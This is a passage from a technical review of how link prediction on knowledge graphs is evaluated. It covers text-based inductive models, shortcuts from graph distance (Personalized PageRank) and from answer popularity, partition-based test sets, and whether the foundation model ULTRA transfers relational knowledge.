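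Wikidata5M also has a fully inductive version, made by sampling small connected subgraphs for validation and testing that share no entities with the training graph. The test set has 7,475 entities and 6,894 triples, so an entity occurs in fewer than two triples on average and the model must rely almost entirely on text. KEPLER, which computes entity vectors from descriptions, had an MRR of 0.402 on this test and 0.210 on the transductive one. The inductive score is higher because the model ranks only 7,475 candidates, compared with about 4.6 million in the transductive test. SimKGC later reached 0.714 on the inductive test, but 0.403 for new entities in Wikidata5M-SI, where it had to rank millions of candidates.

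Daza and colleagues separate this design, which they call transfer evaluation, from dynamic evaluation, in which new entities join the old ones and the model ranks both. For dynamic evaluation they held out 10% of the entities in WN18RR and FB15k-237 for testing and another 10% for validation. The descriptions are dictionary definitions for WN18RR and Wikipedia introductions for FB15k-237. Their model, BLP, uses BERT to turn a description into an entity vector and scores links between entities with a method such as TransE. They compared it with a baseline that averages the vectors of the words in the description, ignoring their order.

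| MRR on unseen entities | WN18RR | FB15k-237 | Wikidata5M, inductive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | 0.180 | 0.173 | 0.362 |
| BLP with TransE | 0.285 | 0.195 | 0.478 |

On FB15k-237, using word order added only 0.022. Daza and colleagues suspect that keywords are enough to identify the people, films and teams in that graph, while WordNet definitions require closer reading. On the Wikidata5M test, the word average put the right answer in the top ten for 79.8% of queries, more than KEPLER's 73.0%, but ranked it first for only 8.2%. Linked entities tend to have similarly worded descriptions, so when there are few candidates, similar wording is often enough to place the right answer near the top, but not to identify it.

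Text-based models that match similar wording also tend to propose the query entity as its own answer, because the text most similar to an entity's description is that description itself. Wang, Zhao and colleagues trained SimKGC to treat the query entity as a wrong answer. On the inductive test, this raised Hits@1 from 39.5% to 60.7%, while Hits@10 fell slightly, from 92.3% to 91.3%. Much of the apparent progress on this test therefore came from removing a single wrong candidate. To measure how well models use the descriptions, evaluators could report results with the query entity excluded from the candidates for every model.

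### Labelling queries by what the text contains

In *Fast-and-Frugal Text-Graph Transformers are Effective Link Predictors*, Coman, Moens and colleagues (2024) describe a continuum between extracting relations from text and completing a graph. The task resembles the former when an entity's description mentions the relation in question, and the latter when it doesn't. A single score over both kinds of query depends on their proportions, which vary with how detailed the descriptions are.

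Suppose two models each have a Hits@1 of 43%, and the descriptions contain the answers to 44% of the queries. The first model gets 90% of those queries right and 6% of the others, while the second gets 50% and 37.5%. The first is good at finding answers in the text but infers very little, and the second is much better at inference. If the descriptions were shortened to contain only 20% of the answers, the first model's score would fall to about 23% and the second's only to 40%.

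Designers can reveal this difference by giving each query one of the three labels and publishing a score for each group. Only the group whose answers are neither contained nor deducible tests inference about a new entity. Reading an answer off a description is a different ability, though still a useful one for people who maintain a knowledge graph.

The labels have to cover all the text a model uses. Kochsiek and Gemulla checked the new entity's own name and description, which is all the text KGT5 uses about a query. SimKGC also uses the candidates' descriptions. If the description of *The Mist* listed its cast, SimKGC could find Witwer there, although his own description doesn't mention the film. Removing an entity's triples from the graph also does not remove its name from other entities' descriptions, so during training a model could be exposed to a "new" actor through the description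 of a known film.

Context facts need the same check, since they can also contain the answer. On the original Wikidata5M, Kochsiek and colleagues found that for about 7% of validation triples, the correct answer was already a neighbour of the query entity under another relation.

Labelling by hand is feasible for a few hundred queries but not for a whole benchmark. *FactNet* (Shen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) automatically links facts in Wikidata to the sentences, infobox fields or table cells that express them on the subject's Wikipedia pages. The method found such evidence for 68% of the 1.55 billion distinct facts. In a manual audit, 92% of the links were correct, but the method missed an estimated 24% of the facts that the pages expressed, most often because the wording differed. An automatic label of "not contained" would therefore be wrong fairly often.

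A designer can also remove the answer from the text. FactNet's graph-completion benchmark masks the queried value in the descriptions given to SimKGC and another text-based model, and includes an unmasked run for comparison. Masking removes answers contained in the text, but a model may still be able to deduce the answer from what remains. If we masked every occurrence of "United States" in Witwer's description, a model could still deduce his citizenship from the word "American".

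### Text about relations instead of entities

Arun, Kumar and colleagues (2025) avoid most of these problems in *SEMMA* by using only the names of relations. A relation's name is the same for every entity, so it cannot contain the answer to a query about one of them. SEMMA extends the foundation model ULTRA, which represents a relation by how it connects with other relations in the graph, such as whether they share heads or tails. SEMMA also uses a large language model to clean up each relation's name and write a short definition. Another model turns these into vectors, and SEMMA links relations whose vectors are similar. It could link *citizenOf* to *nationality*, for example, without having seen either in the graph.

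Averaged over 54 graphs, SEMMA's MRR was only slightly higher than ULTRA's (0.374 against 0.365), but the difference varied widely between graphs. SEMMA scored 0.330 higher on Metafam, a graph of family relationships, and 0.088 lower on YAGO3-10. Arun and colleagues suggest that similar names blur fine distinctions between relations in carefully standardised graphs.

Relation names matter most when the query's relation is missing from the inference graph. If we ask where Dag was born and what he studied, and the graph contains neither relation, ULTRA can't distinguish the two questions and gives the same list for both. Arun and colleagues built tests of this kind from two datasets, FBNELL and Metafam. SEMMA's MRR was 0.058 against ULTRA's 0.025 on FBNELL, and 0.180 against 0.098 on Metafam. These scores are still low, but they show that a name can provide information that the graph lacks.

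The main comparison also suffers from the overlap between pretraining and test data that Shomer and colleagues examined for ULTRA. Arun and colleagues found this overlap in 30 of the 54 graphs. On 22 graphs without it, SEMMA's MRR was 0.353 and ULTRA's was 0.347, a difference about as large as the variation between runs.

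## Answers found by graph distance alone

Even without any text, a model can often find the right answer by ranking entities by how close they are to the query entity in the graph. On most inductive tests in use in 2024, this works so well that a formula from web search, which needs no training and uses no information about relations, comes close to the best trained models. Shomer and colleagues posted this result in 2024 and published it at the data-mining conference KDD in 2025.

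### A random walk that ignores relations

The formula is Personalized PageRank (PPR), a variant of the score that Google's founders devised to rank web pages. Imagine a walker who starts at the query entity and moves along the graph's triples. At each step, the walker jumps back to the start with probability α and otherwise moves to a random neighbour. An entity's PPR score is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run:

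PPR = α × Σ (1 − α)ᵏ Wᵏ x, summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

Here x is a list with a 1 for the query entity and a 0 for every other entity. Multiplying by W moves the walker one step, splitting the probability at each entity equally among its neighbours. Wᵏx gives the probability that the walker is at each entity after k steps, and the factor (1 − α)ᵏ gives longer walks less weight. Shomer and colleagues treat every triple as an unlabelled two-way link, and the calculation also ignores the relation in the query.

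In the semi-inductive test on Dag, the context fact is (Dag, actedIn, Film2) and the restart probability α is 0.15. From Dag, the walker can only go to Film2. From Film2, it goes to Chile or back to Dag with equal probability.

| Steps | Dag | Film2 | Chile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.150 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.128 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0 | 0.054 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.092 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.039 | 0 | 0.039 |
| All steps | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.20 |

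The other five entities score zero because no path leads to them from Dag. If we leave Dag out of the candidates, Chile ranks second for (Dag, citizenOf, ?), behind Film2. Any model that took account of the relation would rule out Film2, since a film can't be a country of citizenship. On this query, PPR has a Hits@1 of 0 and a Hits@3 of 1.

PPR would give the same list if we asked which film Dag acted in, or if Dag had directed Film2 instead of acting in it, but the list does depend on Dag's position in the graph. If Dag had acted in Film1 instead, the top scores would be 0.33 for Film1 and 0.18 for Norway. PPR's highest-ranked country would change from Chile to Norway, as the rule about actors and film countries predicts. Moving Dag from one film to the other therefore exposes a model that always answers "Norway", but not PPR. To show that PPR ignores relations, a tester has to change the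 relations and keep the links.

### PPR on 25 datasets

Shomer and colleagues measured PPR's Hits@10 on 25 datasets: seven transductive, ten with new entities, and eight with new entities and new relations. They left out YAGO3-10 because of its duplicate relations. They also left out NELL-995 and the datasets derived from it, citing an earlier finding that most of NELL-995's triples are too generic or meaningless. The table compares PPR with the best trained model they found for each dataset, and averages the results where a graph has several inductive versions.

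| Dataset | Entities in the test graph | PPR, Hits@10 | Best trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 | 14,541 | 2.7% | 66.6% |
| Its four entity-inductive versions | 1,093–3,051 | 42.7% | 66.2% |
| FB-25 to FB-100 (new relations too) | 2,624–4,445 | 21.4% | 29.6% |
| WN18RR | 40,943 | 46.2% | 59.9% |
| Its four entity-inductive versions | 922–7,084 | 66.0% | 73.4% |
| ILPC22-S | 6,653 | 19.8% | 25.1% |
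| ILPC22-L | 29,246 | 22.5% | 14.6% |

On ILPC22-L, PPR beat the best trained model, NodePiece. The typical gap between PPR and the best model, measured as the difference between their scores divided by the average of the two, was 29% on tests with new entities and 25% on tests with both new entities and new relations. It was 121% on the transductive datasets.

Hits@10 is a lenient measure for a method like PPR. In the toy example, PPR put Chile near the top but could not rank it first, because its scores did not reflect that the query asked for a country. Shomer and colleagues report only Hits@10 for PPR, and PPR's disadvantage would probably be larger on Hits@1.

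### Why the wrong answers are further away

PPR does well when right answers are closer to the query entity than wrong ones. Shomer and colleagues measured the shortest path from the query entity to the right answer and to each wrong answer, counting triples and ignoring their direction. The distance gap is the average distance to wrong answers minus the average distance to right ones. Across the 25 datasets, this gap had a correlation of 0.87 with PPR's Hits@10, so it accounts for about three quarters of the variation in that score.

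With α at 0.15, a two-step walk has a weight of 0.72 and a five-step walk 0.44. The effect of distance is larger than this difference, because the walker's probability also splits among the neighbours at every step. In a well-connected graph, very little of it reaches any particular entity five steps away.

The gap is much wider on inductive tests than on the graphs they come from. GraIL's sampler takes the neighbourhoods of random roots for training and builds the inference graph from what is left, which lengthens the paths to wrong answers. Suppose we add Film3, its country Peru, and Finn, who directed Film1, Film2 and Film3, to the toy graph. Peru is four steps from Dag, through Film2, Finn and Film3. If the sampler again starts from Ana, it reaches Finn through Film1 and puts him in the training graph, which deletes his links to Film2 and Film3. Dag now has no path to Peru, but Chile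 is still two steps away.

In a real graph, deleting a link more often lengthens the path between two entities than disconnects them. Shomer and colleagues compared 12 inductive datasets with their parent graphs, FB15k-237 and WN18RR. The average distance to wrong answers was much greater in the inductive datasets, while the distance to right answers was about the same. They explain this by saying that a true pair usually has several short connections, so if the sampler removes one, another is likely to remain. As evidence, they compared true and false pairs the same distance apart. On the fourth FB15k-237 version, personalised PageRank scores were 200% higher for true pairs at distance two and 328% higher at distance three.

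PPR probably also benefits on the inductive versions of FB15k-237 because their test triples are drawn at random from the inference graph, so another relation may still link the two entities directly. The original test set has no pairs that are directly linked in training. The comparison for the fourth version does include true pairs at distance one, which are easy for PPR.

### Changing the sampler's settings

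Shomer and colleagues also tried to remove the gap by adjusting the sampler. They varied the number of roots and the cap on new entities per hop for both graphs, and generated three datasets from FB15k-237 for each setting. Their table has 17 rows but only 14 different settings, because the default appears four times. The most informative settings are below.

| Setting | Training triples | Inference triples | Distance gap | PPR, Hits@10 |
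|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training cap of 10 per hop | 7,599 | 72,688 | 1.14 | 16.6% |
| Training cap of 25 per hop | 43,077 | 36,054 | 1.46 | 21.3% |
| Default (cap of 50, 10 training roots) | 91,843 | 18,370 | 1.71 | 30.9% |
| 40 training roots | 210,109 | 973 | 3.89 | 40.8% |
| FB15k-237 itself | 272,115 | – | 0.46 | 2.7% |

PPR scored lowest when the training graph was tiny, but even that score was six times its score on FB15k-237. With a cap of 25, the two graphs are similar in size, and PPR still scored 21.3%. The settings only control how many triples the sampler removes before it builds the inference graph. Removing fewer triples keeps distances closer to those in the original graph but leaves less for a model to learn from.

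The size of the inference graph also affects PPR's score. When the number of inference roots rose from 10 to 160, the score fell from 32.5% to 25.9%, although the distance gap widened from 1.60 to 1.93. The larger graph had five times as many triples, so PPR presumably had to rank the right answer above many more wrong ones.

### Dividing the whole graph at once

Shomer and colleagues' remedy is to divide the graph into parts that had few links between them to begin with.

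1. Split the whole graph into groups of entities, with many links inside each group and few between groups.
2. Keep the groups whose properties, such as the distance gap, resemble those of the whole graph.
3. Use one group as the training graph and each of the others as a separate inference graph.
4. If the test should have only familiar relations, delete any inference triples whose relations do not occur in training.
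5. Hide 10% of each inference graph as test triples.

The first step used one of two standard algorithms, depending on the dataset. The Louvain method starts with each entity in its own group, then moves entities and merges groups as long as this increases the share of links inside groups compared with what chance would produce. Spectral clustering uses a matrix of the graph's links to give each entity coordinates, so that closely connected entities end up near each other, and then groups nearby points. In the toy example, Finn has two links to the Dag side and one to the Ana side, so a good partition puts him with Film2 and Film3, cuts only his link to Film1, and keeps the four-step path from Dag to Peru.

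The table shows PPR's Hits@10 with the distance gap in brackets, averaged over the inference graphs. HetioNet is a biomedical graph that had no earlier inductive version.

| Source graph | Original | Older inductive tests | Partition-based tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR | 46.2% (4.1) | 66.0% (6.3) | 45.1% (3.2) |
| CoDEx-M | 9.0% (0.20) | 21.1% (0.78) | 11.2% (0.24) |
| HetioNet | 2.4% (0.55) | – | 2.7% (0.29) |
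| FB15k-237, new relations | 2.7% (0.46) | 21.4% (2.42) | 10.8% (0.48) |
| CoDEx-M, new relations | 9.0% (0.20) | – | 13.2% (0.42) |

Where both an old and a new test exist, the score of personalised PageRank (PPR) was 32% to 50% lower on the new one. Shomer and colleagues report an average drop of 78%, but they divided the drop by the new score instead of the old one. The new graphs also match the originals partly by design, because the researchers selected groups that resembled the original.

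The FB15k-237 row helps to separate the effect of distance from that of short candidate lists. Its new tests have almost the same distance gap as the original graph, but PPR scores four times as high on them, presumably because it ranks 1,835 or 2,606 entities instead of 14,541. On the older tests, which also have short lists, PPR scores twice as high as on the new ones, probably because the distance gap is wider.

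Partitioning works better for some graphs than for others. CoDEx-M yielded only one suitable inference graph with familiar relations. In FB15k-237, relations differ so much between groups that a test with only familiar ones would lose many triples, so Shomer and colleagues used that graph only for tests with new relations. WN18RR and HetioNet have too few relations for tests with new ones.

### What happened to the trained models

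A high PPR score shows that distance is enough to find many answers, but not that trained models rely on it. NBFNet, one of the strongest models on these tests, could in principle rely on distance. As introduced in *Neural Bellman-Ford Networks* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), it starts at the query entity and passes vectors outwards along the triples for a fixed number of rounds, changing each vector according to the triple's relation and the query's relation. It combines the vectors that arrive at each entity into a summary of the paths from the query entity, and uses this summary to score the entity as an answer.

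Zhu and colleagues prove that personalised PageRank (PPR) is a special case of the path calculation that NBFNet generalises. Multiplying fixed weights along each path and summing the products over all paths gives PPR. Adding the edge lengths along each path and taking the minimum gives the shortest distance. NBFNet learns its own versions of these operations, so training could teach it to rely on distance wherever distance predicts the answer.

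Shomer and colleagues therefore trained five models on the old and new tests. RED-GNN works much like NBFNet, and Neural LP learns weighted rules. The table gives average Hits@10.

| Model | WN18RR, older | WN18RR, partitioned | FB15k-237 with new relations, older | FB15k-237 with new relations, partitioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPR | 66.0% | 45.1% | 21.4% | 10.8% |
| Neural LP | 67.6% | 26.4% | 16.2% | 20.0% |
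| NodePiece | 29.8% | 17.2% | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| InGram | 49.9% | 23.0% | 29.6% | 22.0% |
| RED-GNN | 70.6% | 50.3% | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| NBFNet | 72.2% | 52.5% | 24.8% | 26.9% |

They report average falls of 40.6% on WN18RR and 9.5% on FB15k-237, and conclude that removing the shortcut greatly lowers performance. Both averages include PPR. For the five trained models alone, the falls are 42.7% and 1.5%. On FB15k-237, Neural LP, RED-GNN and NBFNet all scored higher on the new tests, although PPR's score halved. This is evidence that these three did not owe much of their earlier score on that graph to distance. The ranking of the models did change, with InGram falling from first on the older FB15k-237 tests to third on the new ones.

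The fall on WN18RR is large for every model, but for NBFNet it comes entirely from one of the two new graphs. On the larger graph, with 8,660 entities, NBFNet scored 75.5%, slightly above its average on the older tests. On the smaller one, with 2,975 entities, it scored 29.4%. PPR showed the same pattern, scoring 66.2% and 24.0%. The graphs have about the same number of triples per entity, so a shortage of facts in the smaller one does not explain the difference. The distance gap, however, is 4.87 on the larger graph and only 1.47 on the smaller. NBFNet did much better on the graph where distance was informative, as we would expect of a model that relies on distance, but two graphs are too few to confirm this explanation.

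### Where partitioning leaves the shortcut in place

Partitioning did not remove the shortcut from the larger WN18RR graph. The distance gap there is wider than the original's 4.1, and PPR beat three of the five trained models. The WN18RR average looks close to the original only because it combines one graph where PPR does very well with another where it does poorly. Partitioning can remove a shortcut that sampling created, but not one already in the source graph. Even a perfect partition would have preserved the distances of the source graph, on which PPR already reached 46.2%.

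Some of these answers may be easy because the test triple has leaked, rather than because other evidence is nearby. WN18RR has symmetric relations, such as *similar to*, so its inference graph can contain a test triple in reverse. The two entities are then one step apart, and PPR is likely to rank the answer near the top.

Later results support this suspicion. Meilicke, Gemulla and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Baseline for Inductive Knowledge Base Completion*, built a baseline from rules that each depend on at most one triple about the query entity. For example, if *y* lists *x* as a friend, *x* probably lists *y* too. The baseline also uses answer frequency, but it never follows a path of two or more steps. The researchers ran it on seven of the nine partition-based graphs and compared it with the foundation model ULTRA, which they did not retrain on those graphs. On the larger WN18RR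 graph, the baseline's Hits@10 was 66.6%, almost the same as PPR's, while ranking by answer frequency alone reached 2.8%. Most of the baseline's success there must therefore come from rules about direct links.

| Partition-based graph (Hits@10) | PPR | Best of the five trained models | One-triple baseline | ULTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR, larger | 66.2% | 75.5% | 66.6% | 71.9% |
| WN18RR, smaller | 24.0% | 29.4% | 43.0% | 38.8% |
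| CoDEx-M | 11.2% | 43.6% | 44.2% | 46.6% |
| FB15k-237, new relations, 1 | 9.1% | 27.5% | 64.4% | 69.6% |
| FB15k-237, new relations, 2 | 12.4% | 33.3% | 59.6% | 64.5% |
| CoDEx-M, new relations, 1 | 10.9% | 47.7% | 44.3% | 45.7% |
| CoDEx-M, new relations, 2 | 15.4% | 26.5% | 87.5% | 91.3% |

Over the seven graphs, the baseline averaged 58.5% and ULTRA 61.2%. Meilicke and colleagues conclude that partitioning does not make the tests significantly more challenging. PPR's low scores on the last five graphs show that distance alone no longer finds most answers there, so partitioning achieved its narrower aim. But a method that makes no multi-step inferences still comes close to the best model. The researchers attribute this to the requirement that training and test graphs share no entities, which distorts how often each answer occurs. Partitioning keeps that requirement.

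Partitioning worked most clearly on the two HetioNet graphs, which the Mannheim comparison leaves out. PPR scored 3.2% and 2.2% on them, while the best trained models reached 72.8% and 85.1%, so closeness in the graph cannot explain the models' results.

### Use of the new tests

*Model Graph Inductive Learning for Knowledge Graph Completion* (June 2026) adopts the partition-based tests from CoDEx-M, WN18RR and HetioNet as a stricter check on its model, but it ranks each right answer against only 50 random entities. Such a small sample includes few of the entities that PPR scores above the right answer, so graph distance becomes useful again for finding it. The paper also takes its baselines' scores from earlier publications, which may have used different numbers of candidates.

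The older tests remain common. *PEARL* (2026) and *QORH* both use all twelve of GraIL's datasets, and *QORH* reports the best MRR on 11 of them. PPR needs no training, so papers that use these datasets could easily report its score beside their own. On the first WN18RR version, for example, a Hits@10 of 80% would be less than three points above PPR's 77.1%.

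## Answers found by popularity alone

Unlike personalised PageRank, which ignores the query's relation, popularity ranking ignores the query entity and orders the candidates by how often each one already appears as an answer for that relation. On the toy graph, it always ranks Norway first, which is right for Ben but wrong for Dag, so only Dag's query distinguishes it from the rule about actors and film countries. If we hide Dag's citizenship, Chile has a count of zero, the same as Film1 or Cleo.

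### The language of a website

In *Joint Matrix-Tensor Factorization for Knowledge Base Inference*, Jain, Murty and colleagues (2017) found that popularity ranking almost matched DistMult, a good embedding model, on FB15k-237, with an MRR of 0.331 against 0.341. On the older FB15k, DistMult was well ahead, with 0.447 against 0.249. Many of the FB15k-237 queries that DistMult answered well were like asking for the language of a website, where the answer was English. DistMult had probably learned that English is the most common answer, not which language each site uses. They blamed the removal of relations with overlapping entity pairs when FB15k-237 was made, which got rid of leaks but also much of the evidence for real inferences. However, their test favoured popularity because it included only tail queries, which often share a few common answers.

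Shomer and colleagues concluded that popularity was a much less serious shortcut in inductive tests than graph distance. On the four inductive versions of FB15k-237, ranking candidates by popularity gave a Hits@10 of 16.1% to 22.7%, while personalised PageRank reached 38.4% to 47.6%. However, they counted all of a candidate's triples, whatever the relation, so a well-connected country could rank first for a question about someone's profession. When a group at the University of Mannheim counted only triples with the query's relation, popularity scored 25.4% to 33.6% on the same four datasets.

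### Why disjoint graphs concentrate the answers

Meilicke and colleagues at Mannheim argue that cutting a graph into disjoint parts makes popular answers more common than in the original. Their example is the *profession* relation in FB15k-237 and its four inductive versions. The last column gives the MRR of ranking answers by popularity on queries for a person's profession.

| Graph | Most common profession | Its share | Share of the top three | MRR |
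|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full FB15k-237 | Actor | 20.7% | 36.4% | 0.432 |
| Version 1 | Singer-songwriter | 38.4% | 83.2% | 0.583 |
| Version 2 | Musician | 35.0% | 82.4% | 0.482 |
| Version 3 | Actor | 66.2% | 92.0% | 0.848 |
| Version 4 | Film producer | 36.9% | 76.9% | 0.669 |

This happens because professions are entities too, so each one can be in the training graph or the inference graph but not both. In version 3, the inference graph includes *actor*, *film director* and *comedian* but not *screenwriter* or *musician*. Anyone in that graph who was both an actor and a musician is now listed only as an actor, and anyone who was only a musician has no profession listed.

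The published shares suggest that this accounts for nearly all of the concentration. *Actor* makes up 72% of the triples that name one of those three professions in both the full graph and version 3. The same comparison for the top professions in the other versions agrees to within two percentage points. The people in the inference graphs are therefore not unusually likely to be actors or musicians; the graphs lack the other possible answers.

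The same thing can happen in the toy graph. Suppose that Film2 has another actor, Gus, who is a Chilean citizen. On the whole graph, choosing the most popular country still gives Norway for Dag, because Norway has three recorded citizens and Chile has one. An inductive test would separate Film2, Chile and their people from the rest. The only citizenship left in Dag's part would be Gus's, so choosing by popularity would give Chile, which is correct. Although the facts about Dag are the same, the query would no longer distinguish popularity from inference.

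*Profession* may be an unusually clear example, though. The group found that popularity alone had an MRR of 0.187 to 0.219 over all queries in the four inductive versions, in both directions. Toutanova and Chen got 0.235 on the full FB15k-237 with a similar baseline. The inference graphs are small, so there are fewer triples to count, and in half the queries the missing entity is the head, which is often one of many people or films. Concentrated answers make some relations much easier, but these figures don't show that popularity works better on the inductive versions overall.

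### Rules that use one triple

Popularity is only one part of the baseline that Meilicke and colleagues built. The baseline uses four rule patterns and versions of them that swap heads and tails. Their examples come from the inference graph of version 3.

| Pattern | Example | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Every entity has the answer c | Everyone is an actor | 66.2% |
| An entity with any triple of relation s has the answer c | Anyone credited with making a film is a film director | 33.3% |
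| An entity linked to d by relation s has the answer c | Anyone who won a certain visual-effects award has the film role of make-up artist | 26.3% |
| Two entities linked by relation s are also linked by relation r | If Y lists X as a friend, X lists Y | 66.6% |

A rule's confidence is the share of its predictions that are correct, counted on the inference graph. For the popularity rule, this is the share of the relation's triples that end in the answer. For the other patterns, it is the share of entities or pairs meeting the condition for which the graph contains the predicted triple. For example, 26.3% of the people who won the visual-effects award were listed as make-up artists.

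To answer a query, the baseline finds every rule that applies to the query entity and gives each candidate the highest confidence among the rules that predict it. On the whole toy graph, with Gus added and Dag's citizenship hidden, the rules for (Dag, citizenOf, ?) give these confidences:

| Rule | Norway | Chile |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Anyone who acted in something | 2/4 | 1/4 |
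| Anyone who acted in Film2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| **Score (the highest)** | **3/4** | **1/2** |

The baseline ranks Norway first. The rule about Film2 predicts Chile, but its confidence is only 1/2 because Dag also acted in Film2 and his citizenship is missing. Each rule uses at most one triple about the query entity, so the baseline cannot follow the path from Dag through Film2 to Chile. In the separated part of the graph, the popularity rule gives Chile a confidence of 1, so the baseline answers correctly there.

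The group ran the baseline with AnyBURL, restricted to these four patterns. Counting and answering took less than six minutes per dataset on an office laptop.

### How ULTRA handles new relations

The baseline was compared with ULTRA, a foundation model that works in three steps, which Galkin, Yuan and colleagues (2023) presented in *Towards Foundation Models for Knowledge Graph Reasoning*.

1. Build a graph of the relations, linking two relations if they share an entity. There are four kinds of link, depending on whether the shared entity is the head or the tail of each relation. In the toy graph, actedIn and citizenOf share heads such as Ana, citizenOf and country share tails such as Norway, and the tail of actedIn, Film1, is the head of country.
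2. Start a neural network at the query's relation and pass vectors along these links. This gives every relation a vector that depends on how it is connected to the query's relation.
3. Run NBFNet outwards from the query entity, using these vectors where it would normally use stored ones, and score the candidates.

ULTRA has only about 177,000 parameters. Galkin and colleagues pretrained it on three graphs, then ran it on others without further training (zero-shot). Its average MRR over 27 inductive datasets was 0.435, compared with 0.342 for the best earlier models, which had been trained for each dataset. On 13 transductive graphs, it scored 0.312, compared with 0.348 for models trained for each graph. Galkin and colleagues suggest that it may have done worse on these graphs because they are larger.

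A model like this could transfer the rule about film countries. In pretraining, it could have learned that the right answer often lies at the end of a path of two relations, one sharing heads with the query's relation and the other sharing tails with it. The path from Dag through actedIn and country to Chile fits this description, even if ULTRA has never seen those relations. But it could also have learned to favour candidates that already answer the query's relation often, which works on any graph too. An MRR does not show which of these it learned.

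### Results on 27 datasets

Meilicke and colleagues ran their baseline on the same 27 datasets and took ULTRA's scores from the ULTRA paper. The table shows the average MRR for each group of datasets, along with the results they reported separately for the popularity rule alone.

| Datasets | Popularity alone | One-triple baseline | ULTRA, zero-shot | Best before ULTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR versions (4) | 0.026 | 0.559 | 0.575 | 0.640 |
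| FB15k-237 versions (4) | 0.199 | 0.487 | 0.497 | 0.477 |
| NELL-995 versions (4) | 0.295 | 0.636 | 0.576 | 0.464 |
| ILPC 2022 (2) | 0.177 | 0.286 | 0.296 | 0.100 |
| Freebase, new relations (4) | 0.270 | 0.362 | 0.395 | 0.166 |
| Wikidata, new relations (4) | 0.166 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.152 |
| NELL, new relations (5) | 0.256 | 0.366 | 0.397 | 0.291 |
| **All 27** | **0.202** | **0.429** | **0.435** | **0.342** |

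The baseline beat the best earlier results on 23 of the 27 datasets, all except the four WN18RR versions. ULTRA beat the baseline on 17 datasets and lost on 10, often by very little. On the first WN18RR version, ULTRA led by 0.648 to 0.646, but that version has only 188 test triples, so moving two answers from second place to first would more than close the gap. On the larger ILPC dataset, the baseline led by 0.292 to 0.290. It was clearly ahead on the first NELL-995 version, by 0.810 to 0.785, and on all four NELL-995 versions it also beat a version of ULTRA fine-tuned on each dataset's training graph.

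ULTRA's published scores may also overstate its performance. When *Reification as a Transferable Vocabulary* re-ran the released model, its MRR on the first NELL-995 version was 0.727. Over the 25 datasets other than ILPC, the re-run averaged 0.430, the baseline 0.440 and ULTRA's published scores 0.447. TRIX, the strongest of four later foundation models in the same comparison, had a published average of 0.462. Different software produced these numbers, so differences of one or two hundredths are not reliable.

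Popularity explains less of the baseline's success than its authors' argument suggests. Ranking answers by popularity alone gives less than half the baseline's average score. On WN18RR it gives almost none of the baseline's score, because the baseline relies mainly on rules about direct links there, as it does on the larger partition-based WN18RR graph. On the first NELL-995 version, by contrast, popularity ranked the right answer first for exactly half of the queries and outside the top ten for the other half. We would see this if the tail of every test triple were the most common answer and the head could not be guessed.

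### Whether ULTRA transfers relational knowledge

Meilicke and colleagues conclude that these results are not sufficient evidence that models transfer relational knowledge to new graphs. Their experiment supports this conclusion, but not the stronger claim that no transfer takes place, because it compares averages. Two methods that each rank the right answer first for 40% of queries might succeed on the same queries or on entirely different ones. ULTRA could therefore infer some answers that the baseline misses, while missing others that the baseline finds by counting.

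There are reasons to expect such differences. The baseline uses only its most confident rule for each candidate, whereas ULTRA combines evidence from many paths. *A\*Net and NBFNet Learn Negative Patterns on Knowledge Graphs* (2024) found that NBFNet can also learn patterns that count against an answer. For example, a city already listed as the capital of one country is unlikely to be the capital of another. The baseline's rules can only raise a candidate's score.

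The baseline also does more than repeat popular answers. The rule about visual-effects awards uses a fact about the person in the query, so it is a simple inference in the sense of the toy example. The friendship rule contains no entity, and Meilicke and colleagues themselves give it as an example of knowledge that could transfer between graphs. The baseline counts how often this rule holds on each new graph, while ULTRA may have learned something similar in pretraining. If so, the two would get the same score even though ULTRA had transferred relational knowledge.

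The baseline fits itself to the inference graph, which could be seen as breaking the rules of an inductive test. Meilicke and colleagues reply that every inductive method reads that graph when it makes predictions, and that ULTRA also extracts summary statistics from it. Even if the baseline did break the rules, a score that counting can reach would not be evidence of transfer, because the baseline never uses the test triples and anyone with the inference graph could do the same counting. Transfer would matter most where there is little to count. For example, the original inference graph for Dag, without Gus, has no citizenOf triples, and the baseline's rules cannot predict Chile.

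Another objection is that frequency is legitimate evidence. If most people in a database are actors, *actor* is a sensible guess for the next one. But the 66.2% share in version 3 results from the way the graph was cut, and the share in the full graph is 20.7%. Popular answers are also of little use in some applications. Moon and colleagues give the example of drug discovery, where researchers look for new facts about rare diseases and little-studied genes. They found that the model RotatE did better than RNNLogic at most levels of popularity, yet RNNLogic had the higher overall score. They propose an adjustable weight for each test triple, based on how popular its entities and relations are, so that evaluators can decide how much popular answers count.

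ULTRA's results on the partition-based tests seem to be better evidence of transfer. Shomer and colleagues concluded that ULTRA was much better at generalising to unseen relations because it had a large lead over their five trained models on the graphs with new relations. But the one-triple baseline came close to ULTRA on those graphs, and the popularity rule alone beat all five trained models on three of the four. On one of the FB15k-237 graphs, for example, the rule reached 49.9%, while the best trained model had 27.5%. Much of ULTRA's lead may therefore come from reading simple statistics off the new graph, which the trained models could not do well for relations they had not seen.

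On the two HetioNet graphs, where distance helps little, ULTRA reached Hits@10 of 69.1% and 86.3% without pretraining on HetioNet. Running the one-triple baseline on the same graphs would show whether simple counting explains these results.

Some evidence for transfer beyond popularity comes from relational databases. *Reification as a Transferable Vocabulary* treats each foreign key, a column that points to rows in another table, as a relation. In a Formula 1 database, for example, a table of race results points to a table of drivers. Across 24 of these columns in two databases, the ULTRA model pretrained on three graphs beat a ranking by degree on only one, while a version pretrained on 50 graphs beat it on ten. Neither version had been trained on these databases, so the difference must come from pretraining. This shows that ULTRA can transfer something more useful than a preference for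 well-connected entities, but not that it makes inferences over several steps, because the controls did not include rules about single triples.

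## Sorting queries by the evidence in the graph

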